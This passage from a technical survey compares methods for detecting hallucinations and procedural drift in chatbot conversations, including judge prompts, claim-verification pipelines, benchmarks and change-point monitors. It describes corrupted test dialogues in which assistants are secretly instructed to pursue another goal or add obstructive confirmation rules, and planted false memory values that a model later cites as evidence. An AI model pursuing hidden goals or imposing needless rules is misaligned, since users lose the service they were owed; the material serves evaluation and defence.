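The average reply in the human study had 3.9 claims, 2.1 of them not verifiable, so checking it takes about seven calls. A plain judge and the checker in *TEA-Bench* each need only one. VISTA took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes to process a FaithDial conversation. That is fast enough for testing a chatbot before release, but the upper end is too slow for checking replies before the user sees them.

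The extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested claim splitting for checking text against documents and found that it multiplied time and cost by two to four with no consistent benefit. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. In their tests, splitting a complex claim significantly improved accuracy only when each part came with its own closely matched evidence. When every part came with the same evidence, accuracy did not improve and often fell.

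VISTA checks every claim in a reply against the same reference text. This may not have mattered much in its tests, where the texts were short, but it could cause more trouble with a long document. Searching for the most relevant passage for each claim would bring the method closer to the setup that worked.

Splitting can also change a reply's meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting can remove context that a claim needs. Suppose the assistant writes, "The entrance has steps, but there's a ramp beside them." Alone, "the entrance has steps" appears to contradict "the entrance is step-free", but the full sentence describes a hotel that a wheelchair user can probably enter.

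Sometimes the model leaves out a claim, and no later step can recover it. Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on 250 replies that declined a request and 250 that complied. It classified 453 of the 500 correctly. In 7 of the 19 refusals that VISTA missed, the model had failed to extract the refusal. One reply began "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request" and went on to discuss passwords and privacy. The model extracted nine claims from this reply, but not the refusal.

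### When a false claim enters the store

If VISTA wrongly accepts a claim, the error can affect every later turn, just as a falsehood in a memory store can, whereas a plain judge's mistake affects only one verdict. For example, if the false claim "breakfast runs from 7 to 10" enters the store, it can support later advice to eat at 7:30 before a tour.

The human study gives an idea of how often this could happen. The students labelled 213 claims as lacking evidence. GPT-5 labelled 41 of these as verified and 20 as out-of-scope. VISTA stores both kinds, so 61 unsupported claims (29%) would have entered the record. With Mistral 7B, the number would have been 197. With GPT-5, none of the eight contradicted claims would have entered the record.

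Storing opinions adds to the risk. In the published prompts, the verifier receives the stored claims as a numbered list without their labels. "This hotel is ideal for wheelchair users" could enter the store as a recommendation and later serve as evidence that the hotel is accessible.

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after an error enters a conversation memory. The researchers planted 133 plausible wrong values in a system that stores records of conversations with text and images. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values remained. The system answered 45% of the related questions incorrectly, compared with 2% after a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the altered record as evidence.

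The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did. When Jiang and colleagues asked the same model to look for errors in its own memory, without telling it whether its answer was correct, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases. These tests measured question answering, not hallucination detection, but VISTA's verifier depends on its store in a similar way.

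One safeguard is to check each entry before saving it. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) matches every entry to the most relevant message and uses an entailment model to test whether the message implies it. If not, a language model corrects or discards the parts that fail. This could be valuable, since Chen and colleagues found that no memory system they measured scored above 62% for the accuracy of extracted entries. But the check catches only errors in recording what was said. If the assistant said that breakfast starts at 7, an entry recording that statement passes even if the time is wrong.

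A "speaker" column like the one in the Lisbon record would let the checker apply the rule from *TEA-Bench*, which counts a claim as evidence only if it traces back to the user, a tool or a reference document.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a record that includes who proposed each entry. The assistant's proposals stay "pending" until the user accepts them. This works well for plans, because the user decides which hotel to book. But accepting a hotel recommendation wouldn't establish that the entrance is step-free, since the user is relying on the assistant for that fact.

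VISTA only adds claims to its store, whereas the Lisbon record marks replaced values. If the assistant had mentioned the 12 May arrival in turn 2, and the model had treated the date as personal information, the claim would have entered the store as out-of-scope. It would still be there after the user changed the date, and could make the old date look verified and the new one look contradicted.

*LEDGER* (2026) separates extraction from storage. A language model proposes claims, and fixed rules determine which are current, trusted or deleted. One version also keeps the original messages and searches them when the record has no answer, because the model may have missed a fact when it was first mentioned. This search can return outdated values because the rules don't filter the original messages.

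Changing one value may invalidate others that depend on it. If the Lisbon user wants three nights from 12 May, the assistant may correctly give 15 May as the departure date. If the arrival then changes to 14 May, the departure date is wrong too, even though nobody has mentioned it again. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) records which claims depend on which others and checks whether a new reply depends only on claims that are still valid. Ordinary software follows these links, but a language model still has to detect the revision.

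## Asking a model to judge the whole conversation

GPT-5 was better at finding contradictions when it read the whole conversation once as a plain judge model than when it followed VISTA's extra steps. A plain judge is also the easiest checker to set up, because a developer only has to write a prompt. But the results depend heavily on how the prompt defines a fault, and even good judges make many mistakes.

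### A prompt for the Lisbon conversation

The following prompt would suit the Lisbon assistant:

> You will read a conversation with a hotel-booking assistant, then the assistant's newest reply. Each turn has a number and a label: user, assistant or tool. Check whether the reply answers the user's latest question and whether any statement in it contradicts an earlier turn. If the user has changed a request, use the latest version. If the assistant openly corrects itself, do not count that as a contradiction. Rely on the user for what the user wants and on tool results for facts about the hotel. The assistant's earlier statements can reveal a contradiction, but they do not prove a claim. List separately any specific fact that no turn supports or contradicts, ignoring opinions and offers of help. For each fault, copy the exact words and give the number of the turn they conflict with. If an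 earlier assistant turn contains the same fault, give the number of the first such turn. Finish with the first of these verdicts that applies: "conflict", "off the question", "unsupported", "no fault". Answer "uncertain" only if a turn has two plausible readings that lead to different verdicts, and state both.

The labels let the judge tell whether a detail came from the booking system or was made up by the assistant. Arize, a company whose Phoenix software monitors AI applications, gives the same advice for its checker and recommends a readable transcript over raw data. With the turn numbers, the judge doesn't have to count turns.

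Instruction 1 covers the general remarks about hotels, which contradict nothing. Instructions 2 and 3 state the rules about corrections and authority, which a judge might otherwise apply inconsistently. Instruction 4 keeps the breakfast hours out of the list of contradictions, so the developer can look them up instead of blocking the reply.

The exact quotation in instruction 5 makes the judge's errors easier to catch. Code can search the reply for the quoted words, and if they aren't there, the judge has invented them. The turn number shows whether the judge found the real conflict. *RankJudge* gives credit only when a judge picks the better of two conversations and also names the faulty turn and the type of fault, because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

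A judge that followed the prompt correctly would give these verdicts:

| Reply | Verdict | Words quoted | Conflicting turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) General remarks | Off the question | None | None |
| (2) "arrival on 12 May" | Conflict | "12 May" | 3 |
| (3) "the entrance has steps" | Conflict | "the entrance has steps" | 2 |
| (4) "7 to 10" (false) | Unsupported | "7 to 10" | None |
| (5) "8 to 10" (true) | Unsupported | "8 to 10" | None |

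If the booking system had returned the breakfast hours, reply (4) would become a conflict and reply (5) would have no fault.

A better prompt can't make up for a weak model. *RankJudge* tested 21 judges, and the weaker ones tended to assign most faults to a single type, whatever the actual fault was. When the researchers rewrote the prompt for a middle-ranked judge, the judge still did not match the best models at its price.

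### Errors planted in agents' records

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* presents HaluCheck, a test of how well models detect hallucinations in text and in the records of agents (chatbots that use tools to carry out tasks). The agent part is closest to checking a conversation. Its records come from five public collections and contain the user's instructions, definitions of the available tools, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results.

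To create a hallucinated record, a language model inserted an error into one turn and then rewrote the later turns to follow from it. There were three kinds of error:

- **Planning:** the agent invents a premise and acts on it.
- **Tool use:** the agent calls the wrong tool or gives it the wrong input, for example by searching for flights to Berlin when the user wants Paris.
- **Perception:** the agent misreports a result, for example by giving an author's ID as 8 when the database returned 5.

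Three language models scored each altered record, and the researchers kept only the records that all three rated highly. Some of the planted errors are still debatable. In one, an agent looking for an Australian actor's science fiction film decides to start with Australian productions. That may be a poor way to search, but it isn't obviously a hallucination. When people inspected samples of 100 records, they accepted about 92% of the planted errors in English and 84% in Chinese.

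The judge received the whole record and the tool definitions. It had to answer "true", "false" or "uncertain", quote any faulty words and identify the turn where the first error occurred. If the agent searched for flights to Berlin and then described the result as a flight to Paris, the search was the first error and the wrong description resulted from it.

The researchers tested 14 models on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows seven of the models. "First error" is the share of correctly flagged records in which the model also identified the right turn.

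| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | First error, English | First error, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 50.5% | 73.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 64.6% | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 66.9% | 46.1% | 69.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.8% | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
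| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 49.9% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate in English and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Chinese. The other 13 models all scored below 55% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% and never answered "uncertain", so it must have flagged records without hallucinations as often as records with them.

Language is probably not the only reason for the gap between the Chinese and English results. The researchers drew the Chinese records from different sources instead of translating the English ones, and more of the planted errors in the Chinese records were questionable. On ordinary factual text, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well in Chinese (84.4%) and English (84.9%).

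The judges' main weakness seems to have been false alarms. They flagged an average of about 80% of the hallucinated records, but their accuracy averaged only about 59% across the two languages. If both averages cover the same records, the judges also flagged roughly 60% of the records without hallucinations.

### Half credit for "uncertain"

HaluCheck gives one point for a correct verdict, half a point for "uncertain" and nothing for a wrong verdict:

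accuracy = (correct verdicts + 0.5 × uncertain verdicts) / all records

A judge that always answered "uncertain" would therefore score 50%, the same as guessing. Abstaining never has an advantage under this rule, because the likelier of two possible verdicts is always at least 50% likely to be right. A verdict that is 60% likely to be right, for example, earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.5. If a wrong verdict subtracted a point instead, abstaining would score better whenever the judge was less than 75% sure.

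No judge answered "uncertain" on more than 2.2% of agent records. The scoring can't explain this low rate, because the prompt doesn't mention how answers are scored. On English passages about invented people and things, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time. The models seem to have recognised when they lacked knowledge of the world, but not when they had misread a long record.

One of the worked examples in the prompt may have added to the confusion. In it, an agent looks up a paper and the tool finds nothing, but the agent still says where the paper appeared and who wrote it. The example gives "uncertain" as the right answer, even though the agent had no source for those details and Arize recommends its checker for catching facts that a tool never returned.

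### Finding the first error

The scores for finding the first error are inflated because they leave out every hallucinated record the model missed. A judge that flagged only 10 of 100 hallucinated records and found the right turn in 9 of them would score 90%. Qwen3 30B had the best score in Chinese, at 68.1%, but it was less accurate than guessing when judging whether a record contained an error at all.

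The researchers also report that, on average, models found the first faulty turn in 56% of records with obvious errors and 45% of those with subtle ones. These averages are lower than most of the scores in the table, probably because missed records count as failures. Planning errors were the hardest to detect and to locate. They may leave less evidence, since a bad premise doesn't have to conflict with any tool result.

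On these averages, the judge flags the record and traces the hallucination to the right turn for about half of all hallucinated records, which is the figure that matters to a developer.

### Fine-tuning and natural errors

HaluCheck fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, training them further on 5,000 examples each of Chinese text, English text and English agent records. The models improved on new examples made in the same way. On tests from other sources, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Like the detectors trained on DECODE, they may have learned to spot traces of how the examples were made.

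The outside agent test came from *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and has 693 human-labelled records in which any errors arose naturally. The HaluCheck researchers compared the 14 models' scores on these records with the models' scores on HaluCheck's own English agent records. They describe the correlations as strong, which is true for recall (0.87, where 1 would be perfect) but not for accuracy (0.17).

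A high correlation for recall may show only that some models flag more records than others wherever they are tested. The low correlation for accuracy is harder to interpret because 13 of the 14 models scored between 65.8% and 72.4% in English on HaluCheck, so small differences could easily change their order. Still, a score a few points higher on planted errors isn't a good reason to choose one judge over another.

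Natural errors were also hard to locate. On the *AgentHallu* records, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for guessing. The researchers had removed every record on which four screening models fully agreed, which made the test harder than ordinary use. Human annotators also had difficulty locating errors. Before discussion, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a record contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

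All these results come from models that are no longer the best. HaluCheck didn't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model. Newer models may well do better, particularly on long records, but HaluCheck doesn't show by how much.

### Judging a legal chatbot turn by turn

Instead of reading an entire record at once, a judge can check each reply as if it had just arrived. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, took this approach with a chatbot that advises people in India on consumer complaints. The chatbot searches a legal collection before each reply, and the detector uses the same collection as evidence. For each reply, it works as follows:

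1. It retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot used, to reduce the chance of flagging a claim only because the search missed its source.
2. A language model summarises the earlier conversation.
3. The model compares the reply with the passages and the summary, quotes each suspect statement and gives a reason.
4. It rates each suspect statement from 1 to 5 for severity, and the detector drops those below 4.

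After the last turn, the model combines the remaining findings and removes repetitions.

The severity rating is meant to filter out harmless remarks. A user asked about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, and the chatbot gave two phone numbers and ended with an offer of further help. Neither the numbers nor the offer was in the legal passages. The model first listed both as suspect, then rated the phone numbers 5 and the offer 1, so only the numbers remained.

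Legal experts held 115 conversations with the chatbot, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations each. Anaokar and colleagues compared their detector with two smaller ones that check each reply against the retrieved passages alone:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
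| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |

The smaller detectors caught nearly every hallucination but often flagged polite phrases, questions and common-sense advice. HalluDetect was much more precise, although nearly half of its flags were still wrong. Its measured recall may be overstated, because the annotators used its output when they labelled the conversations.

The labels also count a phone number or address that was not in the evidence as a hallucination, even if it was correct. This strict rule is like the one in *K-FinHallu*.

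One false alarm shows a weakness in how the detector handles the conversation. The chatbot drafted a legal notice containing an email address the user had supplied, and the detector flagged the address because it was not in the legal collection. The summary of the earlier turns may have left the address out.

The summary probably also hides many contradictions, because the prompt for writing it calls for everything the user said but only the topics of the chatbot's replies. In the Lisbon conversation, it might record that the assistant recommended a hotel but omit the step-free entrance, so a later claim that "the entrance has steps" would contradict nothing in the summary. Omitting details does keep false ones from earlier replies out of the summary, where they would count as true because the judging prompt assumes that the history contains no errors.

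On average, the detector used about 69,000 tokens per conversation, 2.5 times as many as the chatbot. Anaokar and colleagues estimate a running time of about 23 minutes, but they assume the model reads text as slowly as it writes it. In practice the detector should be much faster, though still better suited to reviewing finished conversations than to checking replies before the user sees them.

### A small trained classifier

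A developer who finds a judge model too expensive might train a small classifier instead. Rathore, Aneesh and Singh (2026), in *Temporal Graph Network*, built one that treats a conversation as a graph, in which each turn is a point represented by its embedding. Links join each turn to the next, and also join any two turns that mention the same named person, place or thing. In the Lisbon conversation, a link could join two turns that mention the hotel, even if they are many turns apart.

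The classifier updates the embedding of each turn with information from the turns linked to it. It then weights the turns, combines their embeddings into one, and assigns the conversation to one of six classes. One class is for conversations without hallucinations, and the other five are for different kinds of hallucination.

On DiaHalu, a set of labelled conversations, the classifier correctly judged whether a conversation contained a hallucination 61.3% of the time. A version without the links between consecutive turns scored 62.2%, so the order of the turns added nothing measurable. An earlier graph-based detector scored 43.4%, but its figures are almost exactly what it would get by flagging every conversation, which implies that about 43% of the conversations contained a hallucination. A classifier that never flagged anything would then be right about 57% of the time, only four points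 below the new classifier.

The results for the separate classes are worse:

| Class | F1 |
|---|---|
| No hallucination | 0.66 |
| Reasoning error | 0.66 |
| Non-factual | 0.33 |
| Overreliance on a false premise | 0.16 |
| Incoherence | 0.02 |
| Irrelevance | 0.00 |

Incoherence and irrelevance are the classes closest to a conflict with the conversation, and the classifier almost never identified them correctly.

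Part of the reason is that both classes are rare in DiaHalu, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. Rathore and colleagues tried to compensate by showing it the rare examples more often during training. This stops the common classes from dominating, but it adds no new examples, and a classifier can memorise a few conversations without learning what they have in common. The scores for these classes are also imprecise because there were so few examples to test on.

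Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because overreliance is also rare and the classifier did somewhat better on it. The embeddings are another likely cause. If they lose a distinction, such as "step-free" versus "has steps", the links between turns can't restore it.

The weights show which turns influenced the result, which could help a reviewer, but a high weight doesn't mean that the classifier recognised an error. In one conversation about an invented Harvard professor, the classifier gave the most weight to a turn that described the professor's supposed discoveries, yet it classified the conversation as free of hallucinations.

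A judge model doesn't need training examples of incoherence, because the prompt can define it. This is a big advantage for rare faults. It is probably worth the extra computation when a contradiction could do real harm.

### Commercial checkers

Companies now sell judges of this kind. The hallucination checker in Arize's Phoenix reads the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results. It treats user messages, tool results and retrieved documents as evidence, but gives no independent weight to what the assistant said earlier. It labels a reply "hallucinated" if the reply contradicts the conversation or adds specific facts about the situation that the conversation doesn't contain, and "grounded" otherwise. Under that definition, the checker should flag both "7 to 10" and "8 to 10".

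Twilio, which provides phone and messaging services to businesses, has a checker that separates these cases. It entered public testing on 17 November 2026, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Twilio Adds Hallucination Detection and Task Completion Scoring for AI Agents* (2026). It extracts factual claims, compares them with the company's documents, stored information about the customer and the conversation, and quotes the words behind each finding. There are three types of finding:

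- **External conflict:** the claim contradicts the documents or the stored information.
- **Conversation conflict:** the claim contradicts something the assistant said earlier, or is clearly fabricated.
- **Context gap:** nothing available can verify the claim.

Without the hotel's timetable, both breakfast times would be context gaps. "The entrance has steps" would be a conversation conflict. "Your arrival on 12 May" is harder to classify, because the definition of a conversation conflict mentions the assistant's earlier statements but not the user's. The checker might still catch the date if the stored information included the change to 14 May.

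The output also includes a count of hallucinations, which excludes context gaps. Twilio warns that the model sometimes miscounts and advises developers to count the listed findings themselves. The list includes context gaps, so developers need to leave those out of their count.

Shilovsky (2026), in *Twilio adds voice AI tools to fix live call issues*, reports that Twilio's new checks are meant to help businesses decide when to pass a customer to a person and see where their automated agents need improvement. The hallucination checker runs only after a conversation ends, so it can help businesses improve their agents but can't prompt a handoff during the call it checks.

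The four judges differ most in how they treat the assistant's earlier statements and facts that nothing supports:

| Judge | Assistant's earlier statements | Unsupported specific facts | "Uncertain" allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluCheck prompt | Checked for errors | No explicit rule | Yes |
| Anaokar and colleagues | Assumed correct, but mostly left out of the summary | Flagged | No |
| Arize | Not independent evidence | Flagged | No |
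| Twilio | Used to find contradictions | Listed as gaps | No, but gaps are separate |

Neither company's documentation gives the recall, precision or false alarm rate of its checker. Arize recommends adapting its prompt to each use, which would change these rates anyway. A business that buys either product will have to measure the rates on its own conversations.

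## Finding the turn where a conversation goes off course

A conversation can go wrong even if every reply is true and follows naturally from the one before. Suppose the operator of the Lisbon assistant requires it to check that an adapted room is free before it takes payment. The assistant recommends a hotel, describes the entrance correctly, quotes the right price and takes the payment without checking the room. A test that looks for contradictions between statements won't detect the missing step. It also won't detect the problem if the assistant gradually moves from hotels to restaurants to a customer survey, and the user never gets a booking.

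*DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for replies that are fluent and plausible but depart from the process the agent had to follow.

Checking only the final result can miss such faults. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction, and the agent has to explain that the bank needs written confirmation. An agent that leaves this out can still file the dispute correctly. Of 840 runs, 69% reached the right outcome, but only 14% also met every requirement for the process. The standard was strict, since missing even a minor requirement failed the run. Still, a check of outcomes alone would have accepted 466 runs with a fault in the process.

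### Corrupting a sound dialogue from a chosen turn

To test whether a detector finds the right turn, researchers need conversations in which they know where the trouble starts. Burdisso and colleagues made them from STAR, a collection of role-played dialogues covering 24 tasks, such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud. STAR includes a workflow for each task, which is a chart of the steps and their order, along with the instructions that the role-players received. The researchers gave these instructions to two copies of the model Gemma 4 31B, one as the assistant and one as the user, and then proceeded as follows:

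1. The two models hold a conversation in which the assistant follows the workflow. This produced 2,134 usable sound dialogues.
2. Software picks four evenly spaced assistant turns. In a dialogue with eight assistant turns, these are turns 1, 3, 5 and 7.
3. The models replay the dialogue with the same random seed, so the turns before the chosen one come out the same, apart from minor rewording.
4. Just before the chosen turn, the assistant receives a hidden instruction to misbehave, and the conversation continues from there.

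There are four kinds of corruption. In the examples below, a user called Mark wants to book an apartment viewing and has just given his name.

| Corruption | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong workflow | Follows the steps of a different task | Starts an apartment search and asks for a budget |
| Wrong steps | Skips, repeats, loops, reverses or randomises steps | Announces that the viewing is booked before asking which apartment |
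| Wrong goal | Pursues something else | Promotes co-living spaces instead |
| Conflicting goal | Keeps to the task but adds a rule that gets in the way | Asks Mark to confirm his name, then every other detail |

Each sound dialogue yields 16 corrupted ones, one for each combination of four kinds of corruption and four turns. The full set, DialFork, has 36,278 dialogues, including the originals.

Thirty volunteers checked 428 of the dialogues. They first rated how well the assistant followed the workflow, from 0 to 100, without knowing which dialogues were corrupted. Uncorrupted dialogues averaged 94. For the first three kinds of corruption, the average was 14 when the corruption began at the earliest of the four points and 58 when it began at the latest. The volunteers then read the hidden instruction and confirmed in 91% of cases that the assistant had at least partly carried it out. As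 a control, the researchers paired some uncorrupted dialogues with an instruction that the assistant had never received, and the volunteers judged that the assistant had carried it out in only 8% of these.

Finding the exact turn was harder. When the volunteers confirmed the misbehaviour, they placed its start at the right assistant turn 67% of the time and within one assistant turn 77% of the time. When they were wrong, they usually chose a later turn, probably because a wrong workflow can begin like the right one, for instance by asking for the user's name.

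Conflicting goals hardly belong with the rest of the set. Their ratings rose only from 59 to 70 between the earliest and latest starting points, because the assistant still follows the workflow. An assistant that confirms every detail is tiresome, but few operators would call that a hallucination.

The corruption is also more abrupt than much real drift. In the published examples, the simulated user often objects in the next message, which may make the break easier to detect. A real user might politely go along with the assistant for several turns.

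### Flagging the first improbable step

The live detector of Burdisso and colleagues reads a conversation as it happens. It needs no workflow, but it does need a collection of sound dialogues to learn from:

1. An embedding model converts every turn in the sound dialogues into an embedding, and software groups similar embeddings into clusters. Ideally, each cluster holds turns with the same function, so "Which day would you like?" and "When should I book it for?" end up together.
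2. Each dialogue becomes a sequence of clusters. The detector counts how often each cluster follows the two before it, which gives a probability for every next step.
3. For each sound dialogue, the detector finds the least probable step. It sets the threshold so that only 5% of these minimums fall below it.
4. In a live conversation, the detector assigns each new turn to the nearest cluster, looks up its probability and flags the first turn below the threshold.

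Here is how this might work for the Lisbon booking, with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.02. For simplicity, the example uses only the assistant's turns, and each probability depends on just one earlier step.

| Assistant's step | Step before it | Probability | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the dates | Greeting | 0.60 | No |
| Recommends a hotel | Asks for the dates | 0.40 | No |
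| Takes payment | Recommends a hotel | 0.005 | Yes |

In the sound conversations, the assistant almost always checked the room between recommending a hotel and taking payment. The detector has a count showing that payment rarely comes straight after a recommendation, but it has no rule about room checks.

Another version of the detector flags a sudden jump in surprisal, which is −log p for a step with probability p. With natural logarithms, the three steps above have surprisals of 0.5, 0.9 and 5.3, so the jump at the payment is obvious. This version can miss a gradual change. If the probabilities fell from 0.1 to 0.04 to 0.015, surprisal would rise by only about 1 each time, but the fixed threshold of 0.02 would catch the last step.

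Neither version can replace the earlier checks, because a wrong date or hour would rarely move a turn to another cluster.

### How the live detectors compare with judge models

Burdisso and colleagues tested four versions of the live detector on 18,241 dialogues. They also tested five open-weight judge models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, which read each finished dialogue and flagged the first faulty turn. The table shows the range within each group. The distance is the average number of turns between the flagged turn and the actual first faulty turn, counting both speakers' turns.

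| Method | Corrupted dialogues flagged | Distance from the true turn | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live detectors | 93–95% | 1.9–2.2 | 12–16% |
| Judges without the workflow | 72–83% | 4.5–6.5 | 10–30% |
| Judges with the workflow | 93–97% | 1.8–2.6 | 17–82% |
| Always naming the first turn | 100% | 5.6 | 100% |

Without the workflow, the judges located the fault about as badly as a rule that always names the first turn. Judges also struggled to find the first error in agents' records, but here they had the added problem that they couldn't tell from the dialogue what the assistant had to do. A judge can't notice a missing room check if it doesn't know that the check was required.

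The live detectors had learned this from 1,061 sound dialogues on the same tasks, written by the same model that wrote the test dialogues. The judges saw no examples. Once they had the workflow, they located faults about as well as the live detectors, and Llama 3.3 70B came closest of all, at 1.8 turns. So the comparison supports giving a checker some account of the correct process more than it supports choosing counts over judges. A judge might also do well if it had a few sound dialogues in its prompt or were one of the strongest current models, but the researchers tested neither.

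Operators of booking assistants often write the workflow into the system prompt, where a judge can read it. In that case, the live detector's main advantages are speed and cost, since it needs only an embedding and a table of counts for each turn.

All the methods did worst on conflicting goals. One live detector was off by about one turn for wrong goals and about four for conflicting ones. The judges without the workflow were off by 8 to 10 turns.

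The live detectors' false alarm rate of 12% to 16% is well above the 5% that the threshold was meant to allow, probably because the researchers set the threshold on the same dialogues they had used for the counts. Every sequence in those dialogues was therefore familiar, but a new dialogue may contain a harmless sequence that never occurred in them. Longer sequences are more likely to be new, and one version's false alarm rate rose from 8% when the detector looked back one turn to 12% with two turns and 25% with nine. The rate varied even more with the choice of embedding model, from 3% to 46%. Setting the threshold on a separate batch of sound dialogues should bring the rate closer to 5%.

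As with contradictions, even a rate of 12% would make most flags false if only one conversation in 20 went wrong.

### Matching turns instead of whole transcripts

A company reviewing finished conversations might compare each one with a sound conversation on the same task. The simplest method embeds each transcript as a whole and takes the cosine. Burdisso and colleagues tested whether this could put the four corrupted versions of a dialogue in the right order, from the earliest corruption (furthest from the original) to the latest (closest). They scored the ranking with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation:

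τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

If a method ranks four dialogues and puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

Whole-transcript embeddings scored between 0.52 and 0.75, depending on the embedding model. FlowScore, the researchers' method, scored between 0.81 and 0.85. It matches each turn with the most similar turn in the other dialogue, averages the similarities in each direction and takes the harmonic mean. A corrupted dialogue shares its subject, names and much of its wording with the original, so their overall embeddings stay close, but matching turn by turn reveals the turns that have no counterpart.

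FlowScore ignores the order of turns, which is an odd weakness in a measure of procedure. If the Lisbon assistant took payment and only then checked the room, both turns would still closely match turns in a sound conversation. A method that had to align the turns in sequence scored lower, at 0.72 to 0.74, so respecting order is evidently not enough by itself. Some of the ranking is also easy to recover from the way DialFork was made, since just counting how many opening turns were identical in both dialogues scored 0.68. That count can't be made for a real conversation, which has no sound counterpart with the same opening.

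### Watching for a drop in quality

Another approach is to score the quality of every turn and look for a lasting drop. Engineers have long used change detectors for this in quality control. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and a common form of it is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + m − qₜ − k)

Here qₜ is the quality of turn t, m is the normal level and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose m is 0.8, k is 0.1 and h is 0.5. A turn with a quality of 0.5 adds 0.2, so the alarm comes after three such turns in a row. Good turns bring the sum back towards zero. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

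This trade-off has a mathematical limit. When false alarms are rare, the average delay can't be much shorter than ln γ / D, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D measures how much evidence each observation provides after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this limit to hallucinations that begin partway through a reply. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit was about 1.3 tokens. A trained detector caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those.

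In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested CUSUM and four other change detectors on whole conversations. Each conversation had 100 turns in which the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered in two conditions, one with the full history and one with only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

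With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even in dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history, compared with 82% to 86% with the summary. The models are weak by current standards, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. The drop may therefore come much later in current models, or not at all.

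When a chatbot is in use, nobody knows the correct answers, so a monitor has to rely on other measures of quality. Şenol's candidates included coherence, which an entailment model measures by looking for contradictions between consecutive steps of a reply, and stability, the similarity between repeated replies to the same message. GPT-4o-mini was reasoning consistently from a wrong idea of what was in the warehouse, so its accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 and its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

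The change detectors did poorly too. Şenol counted a detection if the alarm came within 33 turns of a planned change in difficulty, and aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of dialogues without such a change. With the full history, the dialogues without a planned change collapsed as well, so there was no normal level to compare with. When the detectors tracked accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% target. With the other measures, they caught at most 11% of the changes.

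The summaries removed the collapse, but CUSUM on accuracy still caught only 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. This was partly because the monitor averaged the last 20 turns and ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes came at turn 34. When Şenol replaced it with a CUSUM on the raw scores, it caught 14 and 15 of the 18, though it also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 steady Llama dialogues. Coherence, which a real monitor could use, caught only 5 and 8.

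One conversation is simply too short to reveal a moderate drop. Şenol calculates the smallest drop that a monitor can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, as

drop = (1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √(mW)

where W is the number of turns in the average, m is the number of conversations pooled together, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. Starting from 80% accuracy, a 20-turn average from one conversation can reveal a drop of 24 percentage points. That assumes a single look. Checking repeatedly from turn 34 to turn 100 raises the figure to 38 points, and in simulations of the actual detectors it was about 50. Pooling six conversations lowered it to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10.

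The sound dialogues in DialFork average fewer than 16 turns, which is shorter than one of Şenol's 20-turn windows. In a conversation of that length, a skipped step is easier to catch than a decline in quality, because one very improbable step can be strong evidence, whereas one mediocre quality score is not.

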